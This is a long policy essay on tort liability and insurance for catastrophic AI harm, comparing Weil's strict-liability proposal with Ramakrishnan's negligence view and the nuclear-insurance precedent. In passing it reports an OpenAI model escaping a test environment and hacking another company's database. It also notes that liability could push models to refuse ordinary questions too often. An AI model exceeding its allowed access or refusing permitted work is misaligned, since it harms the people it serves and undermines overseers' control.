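This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks regulation avoids the need to estimate catastrophic risk, but it overstates the jury's advantage. Under Weil's rule, *N* is the risk that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have seen at the time of training or deployment. The near miss can help evaluators decide which routes to examine and show what the developer should have known, but it must not raise the probabilities. The jury also needs a more precise answer because it has to name the full sum, while a regulator who wants to justify a test that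 costs $1 million needs to know only that the test is worth more than that.

The economist Robin Hanson had already tried to limit the jury's discretion. Hanson's "foom liability", which Filan believed was the only earlier scheme of this kind, is named after slang for an AI system that improves itself explosively fast. Under its fixed formula, the court would count how many features from a checklist associated with AI catastrophe were present in the case, and punitive damages would rise exponentially with the count. If each feature tripled the damages, for example, a case with four of them would carry a multiplier of 81.

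Weil cites Hanson's checklist but thinks it is less precise than it looks. Many of the features are matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide how to treat a system that was only somewhat self-improving. The checklist also gives every feature equal weight, and the total does not reliably reflect the size of the risk. Weil's formula is based directly on the risk, but it includes terms that nobody yet knows how to measure. In the interview, Filan suggested, as a compromise, that researchers look for a simpler formula that approximates Weil's. Weil welcomed the idea and said a legislature could write such a formula into a statute, but he thought the technical work was not ready.

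### The Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages

Under current law, the volunteers in the clinical trial would probably receive no punitive damages. They would have to show malice or recklessness, which Weil describes as conduct so bad that even "a normal unreasonable person wouldn't have done it". A developer that ran the usual tests and honestly believed its system was safe would fall far short of that standard.

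Weil would let courts award punitive damages without finding a culpable state of mind. He argues that if these damages exist because compensation alone deters too little, the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. Shavell and another economist, A. Mitchell Polinsky, made much the same argument decades ago, and courts did not adopt it. Weil doubts that courts will now adopt it from a less prominent author. Many lawyers see punitive damages as a way for society to condemn bad behaviour, and on that view it makes little sense to punish a company that took reasonable care. A court also could not easily limit the change to AI, so it would affect the rest of tort law. Weil thinks the side effects would be modest, because regulation has largely replaced lawsuits in other fields with catastrophic risks, such as nuclear power.

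Even if a state dropped the requirement, the US Constitution would still limit punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation violated due process. It declined to set a firm limit but said that few awards far above single-digit ratios would be constitutional, and that where compensation was already substantial, one to one might be the highest ratio allowed. Punitive damages in the clinical-trial example are 200 times the compensation, and the version that corrects for the odds of a near miss needs a ratio of 2,000 to 1. At nine to one, the volunteers would share $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion risk.

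Weil acknowledges the courts' reluctance but says some precedents support high ratios. In probably the most helpful, *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. The case seems close to a near miss, but TXO had acted in bad faith, and the Court later explained in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that potential harm in such cases means harm to the plaintiff. It also held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of the $1 trillion in Weil's example would fall on people other than the 100 volunteers.

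This may be the proposal's most serious legal difficulty. Weil suggests that a statute might satisfy the Court by giving companies clear notice of what they could owe. A statute would help with notice, which is one of the concerns behind the due-process cases, but it would not obviously resolve *Philip Morris*, which is about whose injuries a jury may count.

### Why Weil prefers a statute

Weil has other reasons for wanting legislatures to act first. Courts can only decide the cases that reach them, and they can't credibly announce in advance how they will rule. If AI advances quickly, courts may not decide the early cases in time to influence anyone. With a statute, developers could know what they would owe before the first near miss happens, and only a legislature could require insurance. Weil also suggests sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, so that the volunteers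 would not keep all of an award 200 times the size of their injuries.

One of the smaller changes, allowing damages for the value of a life to the person who lost it, would also need a statute. When someone dies, the estate can sue for what that person suffered beforehand, and close relatives can sue for their own losses, but almost no state allows damages for the loss of life itself. Read literally, these rules would set damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since no one would suffer first and no relatives would survive. Weil's *N* stands in for damages that victims could never collect, so a very literal court could set it at zero as well. Weil doubts that any court would, but expects courts to undervalue deaths unless legislatures change the rule.

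Weil told AXRP that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always make it harder to sue, and that many of the state legislators Weil had spoken to were afraid of antagonizing technology companies. Weil hopes that public fear of AI will one day make politicians consider banning or pausing its development, and that making companies pay for their risks would then look moderate. Californians could also adopt strict liability through a ballot initiative, and Weil has offered to advise anyone who tries.

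Weil has since kept to the proposal's main points. Harvard Law School's notice for a February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, lists strict liability, punitive damages for uninsurable risks, and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. In October 2026, Weil was still calling for changes that would make AI companies accountable for catastrophic risks (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil 2026).

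### Harms that no lawsuit would reach

The proposal would mostly not work on governments. Sovereign immunity protects them from lawsuits unless they agree to be sued, and officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of damages, which taxpayers would cover anyway. Liability would therefore lose most of its effect if a government took over the leading AI companies. A developer might also be liable for what happens after a foreign government's hackers steal its model, even if no amount of spending could have kept them out. Weil accepts some security rules and direct government help for that case.

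A developer could also move to a country with weaker liability law. People could still sue it wherever its systems caused harm, but those who won might find no assets there to seize. Weil would like countries, particularly the United States and China, to sign treaties to enforce one another's judgments, but he doubts that this is feasible.

No one could sue over some harms, such as an election swung by AI-generated misinformation. Weil is more concerned about companies that publish their models' weights. If Meta releases a model and terrorists adapt it to build a bioweapon, a court could plausibly hold Meta liable. But suppose Chinese labs learn from the release and begin to catch up, OpenAI rushes in response, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. Meta's release would have made the injury more likely, but no court would make Meta pay for it. Weil concludes that open models may need some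 direct regulation.

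## The case for negligence backed by regulation

Weil wants frontier AI to be governed mainly through lawsuits, with regulation filling the gaps. Van der Merwe and colleagues argued for roughly the reverse in May 2024 on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. They called tort law's role "important, albeit subsidiary" and said that anyone forced to choose between tort law and regulation should probably choose regulation. Weil replied that August. In 2026 Ramakrishnan, one of van der Merwe's two coauthors, argued in a 90-page article in the Yale Journal on Regulation that negligence is the best liability rule for AI, but that no liability rule is enough.

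### The 2024 exchange

Van der Merwe and colleagues thought careless developers could already owe large damages. Besides the worm that escapes during testing, they imagined a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money, and a company that releases a model without checking whether criminals could misuse it. Under existing negligence law, the developer is plausibly liable in all three cases. Courts treat a breach of a safety statute, or of an industry's usual precautions, as strong evidence of carelessness. A developer that skips the tests its competitors run therefore risks liability as well as physical harm.

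Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey covered similar ground for non-lawyers that year in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. The 65-page primer explains what developers could owe if their models cause large-scale harm or help someone else cause it, and how they might reduce that exposure. The worm example has since become less hypothetical. Ramakrishnan recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database.

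The three authors still expected lawsuits to fall short in several ways. A victim of bank fraud may never learn that the thief used AI. Cases take years, and most settle before a judge makes new law. Liability also least restrains the companies that most underestimate their risks, because a company that wrongly thinks its model is safe expects no lawsuits and releases the model first. A regulator can require the same tests of every company, whatever it believes. The authors would keep tort law alongside regulation because courts can judge new technology case by case, and because industry would find it harder to influence the courts of fifty states than one agency.

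Weil replied that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Governments can tax carbon because they can measure a tonne of it, but nobody can measure how much a particular decision at an AI lab adds to the risk. Harm from AI should be easier to trace to a company than harm from a tonne of carbon, so Weil would charge companies for the harm rather than the risk.

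### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because a developer would pay for all the harm its model does while other people keep much of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would owe the victim the stolen money. He doubts that any court would accept this.

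Suppose a new capability would earn the developer $10 million, give other people $50 million of benefits that the developer can't charge for, and lead to $20 million of harm through misuse. Society would gain a net $40 million. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm and lose $10 million overall, so it would remove the capability. Under negligence, a court should find the release reasonable, so the developer would owe nothing and keep the capability.

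Developers make many decisions like this, often about what a model will discuss. If a developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer about safe doses of a common medicine to hurt themselves, it will probably train the model to refuse too often. It might also leave the consumer market and sell only to businesses, whose staff are less likely to confide in a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Ramakrishnan notes that liability has probably already driven some useful vaccines off the market.

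Weil would reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a $50 million subsidy gives the developer a reason to keep the capability. Subsidies also lead to the right decision when the capability does more harm than good. If the benefits to others were only $5 million, a developer that received a $5 million subsidy and paid for the harm would lose money and drop the capability.

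But the subsidy has to depend on the capability. A lab that receives $50 million for AI research in general keeps the money whether or not its model answers questions about medicine, so answering them still costs it $10 million. Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature could run a subsidy scheme that precise. He is surely right about everyday capabilities, but his objection is weaker when the possible harm is larger. A capability that adds a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion, and few chatbot features are worth that much.

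A legislature could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leave the rest to negligence. Ramakrishnan objects that courts would struggle to say which capabilities qualify. The ability to attack a power grid autonomously presumably qualifies, but the ability to find flaws in sophisticated software, or in simple software, is a less clear case. The only sensible way to decide is to weigh the risks of each capability against the reasons for releasing it, which courts already do in negligence cases. The benefits matter because a published model that helps criminals break into networks may help defenders more.

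He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread until they are too common to count as abnormally dangerous. Weil calls frontier training uncommon "at least with current technology". Both could be right, since training the most advanced models may remain rare even as last year's dangerous capabilities become common. A court would have to decide whether it was classifying frontier training or the capabilities themselves. A statute could settle this in advance, but it would need a list that someone keeps up to date.

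### When releasing the model is the careless act

If a capability does more harm than good, negligence works only if courts will call the release itself careless. Weil thinks they mostly won't. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that if nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, a court cannot identify a precaution that the developer failed to take.

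Ramakrishnan replies that courts can find it negligent to go ahead with an activity at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts let drivers decide whether a trip is worth the risk to others, but Ramakrishnan thinks drivers get this leniency because people accept the risks of driving as part of ordinary life, which they have not done with the risks of dangerous AI.

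He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions. A company that admitted to releasing a model it couldn't control would risk punitive damages.

This is a good reply when nobody should have released the model. It is less convincing for a frontier model that millions of people find useful but that has a small chance of causing a disaster. That is a much harder case than a drug nobody should take. The lawsuits he cites mostly concern harm to individual users, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat a decision to accept a catastrophic risk.

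Weil's point about new safety methods is harder to answer. He argues that a developer can satisfy the negligence standard with established practices, so only strict liability rewards it for inventing better ones. This matters a great deal if nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. Weil overstates when he says that van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledged his point. They said strict liability gives "especially clear incentives" to go beyond what regulation requires, but that negligence can also do so, because a company that ignores its industry's standards looks careless. This pressure helps a new method spread once several companies use it, but gives a company little reason to develop one first.

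### What a company with $5 billion would do

To illustrate Shavell's result that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence, Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected total cost if liable | Society's expected total cost |
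|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan says negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. If courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer spends $50 million and owes nothing, which is less than the $60 million the basic regime would cost it. If courts require the comprehensive regime, compliance costs $200 million, and the developer does better to choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy, so the stricter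 standard would leave the public less safe. On these figures, the developer would need to have about $30 billion to lose before the comprehensive regime was worth adopting.

Ramakrishnan also thinks a negligence standard gives the company's own lawyers more influence, because they can tell executives that good testing may help the firm's defence in court. Under strict liability, the quality of the testing is no defence.

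### Gaps in product and vicarious liability

Ramakrishnan lists other cases, besides stolen models and models used only in-house, that product liability would miss because there is no commercial sale. A developer might give a copy to an outside tester whose employee steals it, or publish the weights for non-commercial reasons.

He also worries about what jurors would consider. Under California's standard instruction on defective design, jurors weigh a product's benefits against its risks, taking account of safer alternative designs. But developers do not design a model's weights in the usual sense, because training finds them through automated trial and error. A question about alternative designs is likely to confuse the jury if the real complaint is that the company tested too little or that its staff missed signs of misuse.

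Courts also developed product liability largely to protect consumers. In 1998, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser maker after someone turned its product into a weapon. The claim failed because the plaintiff couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Victims of an AI-assisted attack might lose for a similar reason if the model worked as its users expected. Ramakrishnan remains open to strict product liability for the worst malfunctions, in addition to negligence.

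Other scholars would treat an AI agent like an employee and make its developer or user pay for its wrongs, as employers do under vicarious liability. But employers are liable only for what employees do as part of the job. If an agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger along the way, a court could well decide that the fraud was outside its job. And once a developer has published a model's weights, the model no longer acts for the developer.

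Courts would also have to ask whether the model itself acted with reasonable care. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made the answer up, it was arguably negligent. If it took the answer from a faulty database that its developer supplied, it may have behaved reasonably, in which case the developer would escape vicarious liability even though the mistake was the developer's.

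### Two changes to negligence law

Vicarious liability would help some victims whom negligence law now leaves out. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer usually can't sue for negligence, because developers have no general duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss. A child distressed by a chatbot's sexual conversation often can't sue for negligence either. Ramakrishnan compares the sales agent to a famous stock trader's parrot that escapes and starts talking about share prices. Someone who loses money by investing on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader, and current doctrine treats the AI agent the same way.

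This is also a problem for Weil. If Ramakrishnan is right about current law, the victims of the online scams in one of Weil's near misses might have no claim even if they could prove the developer was careless. Without a claim, there would be no lawsuit in which to award punitive damages.

Ramakrishnan's first reform is a wider duty of care, under which developers would have to take reasonable care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs, such as fraud, if a person did them. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank that had reason to know an employee might commit fraud. A developer is more closely connected to its agent than a bank is to an employee, because the developer made the agent. A general duty not to cause distress would go too far, because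 users might then sue a company for retiring a chatbot they had grown attached to.

The second reform would make negligence easier to prove. A judge can normally end a case before it reaches the jury if the plaintiff has no evidence of carelessness. Under what Ramakrishnan calls the behavioural malfunction doctrine, proof that the model had clearly malfunctioned would be enough to reach the jury. Jurors would then be allowed, but not required, to find the developer negligent without expert testimony or internal documents. Courts already allow this under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* for accidents of a kind that usually result from carelessness. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

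Courts could define a malfunction as conduct that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, a breach of clear public expectations about safety, or a departure from what the developer intended. Under this definition, a chatbot that urges a user to commit suicide has malfunctioned, but one that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis has not, so the patient would need other evidence. The rule would help plaintiffs who can't find an expert willing to testify. Many experts on frontier models used to work for their developers and may still own shares, and independent testers depend on those companies for access.

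Under Weil's strict liability proposal, courts would not have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, which he thinks they would find hard in such a technical field. Ramakrishnan's rule makes that question easier for plaintiffs, but a jury still has to answer it, and the developer can bring its own experts. Strict liability is simpler for compensation alone, but Weil's full proposal is not, because it also requires an estimate of catastrophic risk, which he concedes is the more formidable task.

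Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability might also deprive plaintiffs of the leniency on causation that courts show when a defendant is clearly at fault. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. A federal appeals court awarded full damages without proof that a search would have saved him. Under strict liability, a plaintiff suing over a cyberattack would not need to show fault but would still have to prove that the defendant's model, and not some other tool, made the attack possible. Ramakrishnan admits that it is speculative whether judges would then be stricter about causation.

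### Why developers might avoid looking for risks

Neither reform addresses Ramakrishnan's greatest worry about tort law, which is that it may discourage developers from testing for dangers. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, the results are evidence that its model can cause that harm and that the company knew. Plaintiffs can use this evidence to prove causation and seek punitive damages. The developer can show a jury the same tests as proof of care, but its lawyers may still prefer that nobody run them. Makers of other dangerous products also have this reason to avoid testing, though regulators often require them to test. In AI, most of the leading experts work for the developers, so everyone else depends on those companies to identify the risks.

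In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislatures might require developers to document risks, treat the documents as evidence of care, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. Ramakrishnan now thinks strict liability would solve only part of the problem at most, because juries would still punish companies that knew about a danger. Evidence of causation would also become more damaging, since plaintiffs would no longer have to prove fault to win an award.

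He gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If customers can use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer keeps records that could link its model to a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, victims may never prove which model the attacker used, so the riskier form of release carries less legal risk. Under negligence, the developer must at least weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury might find the release careless, a consideration that strict liability removes.

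The punitive damages Weil proposes might make the problem worse. They depend on the information the developer had, so a developer could reduce what it owes by learning less, unless courts also considered what it should have found out.

Ramakrishnan also warns that, after a disaster, a developer that expects to lose a ruinous lawsuit has little left to protect and might race to build a more powerful system in the hope of earning enough to survive. He suggests several statutes that could improve developers' incentives. Companies would pay extra damages if they had failed to look for and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors might be personally liable if the company had hired no such investigators or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used.

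He doubts that these would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to have legal power to check that developers are investigating their risks before anyone gets hurt. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now says they are emerging. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

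Weil objects to regulation because agencies understand the technology less well than the companies do, so some rules would be too strict and others too lax. He also says no set of rules could guarantee safety, short of a global ban above some level of capability. These objections are strong against an agency that tells developers how to build their models, but weaker against one that makes developers investigate and report what they find, since such an agency needs to know less at the start and would learn from the reports. Weil's proposal also depends on that information, because jurors can't estimate a catastrophic risk that nobody has studied.

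### The American Law Institute's project

Ramakrishnan also has a chance to influence the courts more directly. He and Mark Geistfeld of New York University are the reporters, or lead drafters, for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project the institute announced in 2024 and is still working on. Geistfeld has argued that strict liability would make compensation through insurance much more expensive.

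The project will produce non-binding principles for courts and legislatures. Geistfeld said at the announcement that there were not yet enough court decisions to summarise in a Restatement. The project covers bodily injury and property damage and leaves defamation, privacy and copyright to other projects, although the institute may later consider a broader approach. The malfunction rule would fit within that scope, but most of the wider duty of care would not, because it mainly concerns people who have lost money or suffered distress.

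## Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance is a common answer to the judgment-proof problem because it makes a developer secure the money to cover a large loss before it happens.

Weil proposes that legislatures require developers to carry liability coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before deploying a model, the developer would have to persuade an insurer to write an affordable policy, presumably by showing that the model was safe. If no insurer agreed, the developer could ask its investors for enough capital to cover the risk itself. If it could do neither, it could not deploy the model. Weil accepts that this is partly regulation before any harm occurs, but the decision to allow deployment would rest with a company that loses money if it is too lenient.

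Insurance also puts a price on the risk straight away. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover and the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance each year of having to pay all of it. The premium will be at least $100 million a year, even if the developer thinks the risk is negligible. If better safeguards halve the risk and the insurer can tell, the developer saves $50 million a year. If the insurer can't tell, the developer saves nothing by being careful, and the insurer now pays for its accidents. This weakens the developer's motive to take care, a problem called moral hazard.

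A check at deployment would also come too late for a model that escapes during testing, as one of OpenAI's did in July 2026. Nuclear law deals with a similar problem by requiring some cover before a reactor operates. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company that stores fuel at a reactor site must have $1 million of cover even before it is licensed to run the reactor.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

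Nuclear power is the main precedent for compulsory insurance against catastrophe. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private investment in reactors, and has extended it through 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes a system that caps the industry's liability for an accident and guarantees funds up to that cap.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
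|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158,026,000 per reactor | About $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Total, which is also the cap on liability | | About $16.3 billion |

The pool is a set of promises to pay after an accident. If an accident did $2.4 billion of damage, the site's insurer would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would split the other $1.9 billion, at $20 million per reactor, however well they had run their own plants. Owners pay at most $24,714,000 per reactor in a year, so collecting the maximum total would take seven years, and victims might have to wait.

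Owners must show every year that they could pay their share, for instance with a letter of credit or accounts that show enough cash. If an owner doesn't pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, can pay on the owner's behalf, claim its property as security and suspend its licence. The commission can also suspend or revoke the licence of an owner without adequate primary cover. Weil wants AI to be subject to a similar insurance condition.

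In return for the cap, reactor owners take on all liability to the public, including for accidents that a supplier caused. After a severe release of radiation, they also give up most of their legal defences. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, only one pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells the liability cover. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or roughly 0.2% of the $500 million limit.

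No American accident has yet used up the first layer. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million.

Modest claims under the Price-Anderson Act have been paid promptly, but nobody has had to collect from the industry pool. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, cost the public more than $90 billion. The cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest. Critics call the cap a subsidy for nuclear power. Supporters of the cap reply that victims who relied on ordinary lawsuits might be paid later or not at all.

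### A cap for AI developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear scheme to frontier AI. The adapted scheme would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the way the system failed, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). Ordinary tort law would still cover everything else.

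For these events, the developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else would be liable. Making one company responsible saves the cost of arguing over blame. It also lets insurers commit all their capacity to that company, instead of holding some back for its suppliers and customers. The law would require the developer to carry insurance and would cap its liability.

Trout argues that insurance would also restrain the overconfident developers van der Merwe and colleagues worry about, because those developers would have to pay premiums for a risk they don't believe in.

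Weil objects to the liability cap because the public would bear any harm above it. He thinks developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes, directly or through insurers. The nuclear cap came with detailed safety rules, which Weil believes can make a reactor safe. He doesn't think rules can do the same for very capable AI, so a cap would remove an incentive to take care without a reliable replacement. In his view, the nuclear model makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims.

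How much this matters depends on the size of the cap. For a developer that could pay at most $50 billion, a cap at the nuclear level of $16.3 billion would reduce its maximum loss by about two-thirds. But Trout suggests that raising the cap much above $200 billion would add little further care, and a $200 billion cap would not protect this developer at all, since it would go bankrupt long before reaching it. Weil's objection is therefore strong against a low cap but much weaker against one that high. He also goes a little too far in treating the nuclear model as only a means of compensation. A small company that must buy insurance for more than it owns has to pay for risks it could otherwise ignore, even if its liability is capped.

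If the cap is high, however, insurers won't sell enough cover to reach it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of liability and property cover, even by combining several policies. That would leave $180 billion of a $200 billion liability uninsured. Trout would have the government insure the rest for a fee, while Weil relies on punitive damages.

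### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes another way to cover the gap. When a frontier developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on the guaranty funds through which American insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails. Friedman was a law student at the University of Pennsylvania and spent the summer of 2025 as a research fellow at LawAI. Open Philanthropy made a grant for LawAI's summer fellowships, but no record links it to Friedman's.

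If a catastrophe cost $150 billion and the developer responsible could pay only $50 billion, its four equally risky rivals would each owe $25 billion of the remainder. Friedman hopes this prospect would make companies watch one another, agree on safety standards and share methods for controlling their models. At present, a company that invents such a method gets little of the benefit when others copy it, but it would have a reason to give the method away if it might have to pay for a rival's disaster.

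The nuclear industry provides some evidence that companies can police one another. It has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to the history that Trout cites, when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took its concerns to the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. But the institute could rely on a regulator with the power to close plants, and AI developers have no equivalent regulator.

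Friedman's proposal could also weaken each company's motive to take care, since its rivals would pay for part of the damage. The simplest remedy is to require the company that caused the harm to spend all its assets first, so that they work like a deductible. Friedman points out that this moral hazard already exists, because a judgment-proof company leaves its victims to bear the losses it can't pay for. The proposal would shift those losses to the company's rivals, who are in a better position to object.

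But Friedman would allow exceptions if a company's failure might set back safety research or let less scrupulous owners buy its assets. The rescued company might have to repay its rivals over time. Large developers would probably all claim to qualify, and a company that expects a rescue has less reason to be careful.

Friedman suggests basing each company's share of the bill on measures such as computing power, the number of model parameters and AI revenue. These mostly measure size, so a careful developer would owe as much as a careless one of the same size unless the formula also included safety practices. The group of companies sharing the bill is also small. The nuclear pool spreads a loss over 95 reactors, at no more than about $166 million each, whereas a $25 billion bill could bankrupt a start-up. A catastrophe would probably also make investors wary of every AI company just when all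 of them needed to raise money.

### Whether insurers make their clients safer

All these proposals depend to some extent on insurers, or on rivals acting like insurers, to reduce risk as well as pay for losses. In a 2025 paper, Trout examines when insurers prevent enough harm to outweigh the moral hazard they create. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, though GovAI and another non-profit paid for the research. Trout thanks Weil, Arnold and Anderljung in the paper for early guidance.

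Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. In one American study that Trout cites, safer drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount, and they then became 30% safer still. Car insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. With pollution, insurance sometimes appears to make small, frequent leaks worse, but it appears to reduce catastrophic ones, such as oil spills.

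*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, a 2022 article by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, explains why insurers often do little to make their clients safer. An insurer that pays to make a client safer may lose that client to a competitor, which can offer a lower premium because the risk has fallen. Abraham and Schwarcz make an exception for specialised insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. It is also the only provider of its compulsory cover, so its clients cannot switch to a competitor.

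Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, but probably a closer one, because software and its attackers change quickly. In a 2025 paper on the lessons of cyber insurance for AI, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff find that insurers struggle to measure how secure a company is, and set premiums largely by things that are easy to check, such as size and industry. A company that improves its security may therefore see little change in its premium.

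Schwarcz and Wolff also found that cyber insurers help clients hire lawyers who keep damaging information out of court. This lowers what the insurer pays, but it can leave the underlying problem in place. The same could happen with AI. Ramakrishnan fears that developers will be reluctant to look for dangers, and their insurers might share that reluctance.

Trout replies that crude prices are still useful. If premiums rise with the scale of a company's operations, the company has a reason to release fewer risky products, even if the insurer can't judge how carefully the company built each one. Insurers can also refuse cover to clients who don't take a particular precaution, as cyber insurers do when they require two-factor authentication.

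Trout also points out that cyber insurers have mostly priced their risks well overall. In 2017, they paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected, even though the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. This shows that insurers made money, partly by excluding the worst disasters from their policies, but it is weak evidence that their clients suffered fewer attacks.

Insurers do worst with dangers they haven't anticipated. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while business interruption insurers had not and lost heavily. Trout concludes that listing possible AI disasters in advance would be especially valuable. Insurers also find it harder to reduce losses from deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to make a weapon, which is among the disasters that worry AI scholars most.

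### How the liability rule affects insurance

A single insurer for all frontier developers could not lose clients to competitors. Under negligence, however, it would want every client to meet the existing safety standard but might not want that standard to rise. Courts look to industry practice, so research that raised the standard would make any client that failed to keep up easier to sue. Trout therefore thinks strict liability works better with insurance, although in practice an insurer might still accept gradual improvements.

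In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, which the American Law Institute summarises, Geistfeld argues that the many tort scholars who favour strict liability overlook how much wider liability would add to the cost of compensating people through insurance. These scholars think fault in AI cases will usually be too hard to prove, and they expect developers' insurance to compensate the injured efficiently. But liability insurance is expensive, because some of the premium goes on lawyers and on working out who caused the injury. A victim's own health insurance can usually pay without establishing cause or fault.

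This is a good argument about everyday injuries, but it is less relevant to catastrophes, where deterrence matters more and the victims' own insurers might be unable to pay either. A mandate limited to catastrophes, like Trout's, would also leave most everyday claims unaffected.

### What the law should require

Trout warns that a badly designed mandate would achieve little. If the law made many AI companies carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, insurers would compete for the business, exclude the worst disasters wherever the law allowed it, and wait for claims before working out what to charge. Insurance insiders told Trout that insurers give far more attention to policies above roughly $100 million.

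Trout would instead require only the few frontier developers to buy insurance, with a coverage limit of perhaps $2 billion or more, against named catastrophes that the insurer could not exclude. Developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, as Trout expects Google and Microsoft would otherwise do.

Trout and Weil disagree here, because Weil would let a developer with enough capital insure itself. Nuclear regulations also allow this for the primary layer if the owner can show adequate resources. A very rich developer that insures itself still has its own money at stake, but it doesn't have to convince a more cautious outsider that its model is safe. That outside check is one of Weil's main reasons for wanting insurance, so Trout has the better argument, provided that someone is willing to sell the cover.

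Based on conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. A $500 million policy would then cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million for a nuclear site. Probably no insurer would sell a policy much above $500 million.

Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and would return any surplus to them. If developers refused to form one, the government could make insurers form a joint pool, which would probably charge more. Governments have had to push insurers before, in the early years of nuclear power and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when affordable terrorism cover became scarce.

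### The market in 2025 and 2026

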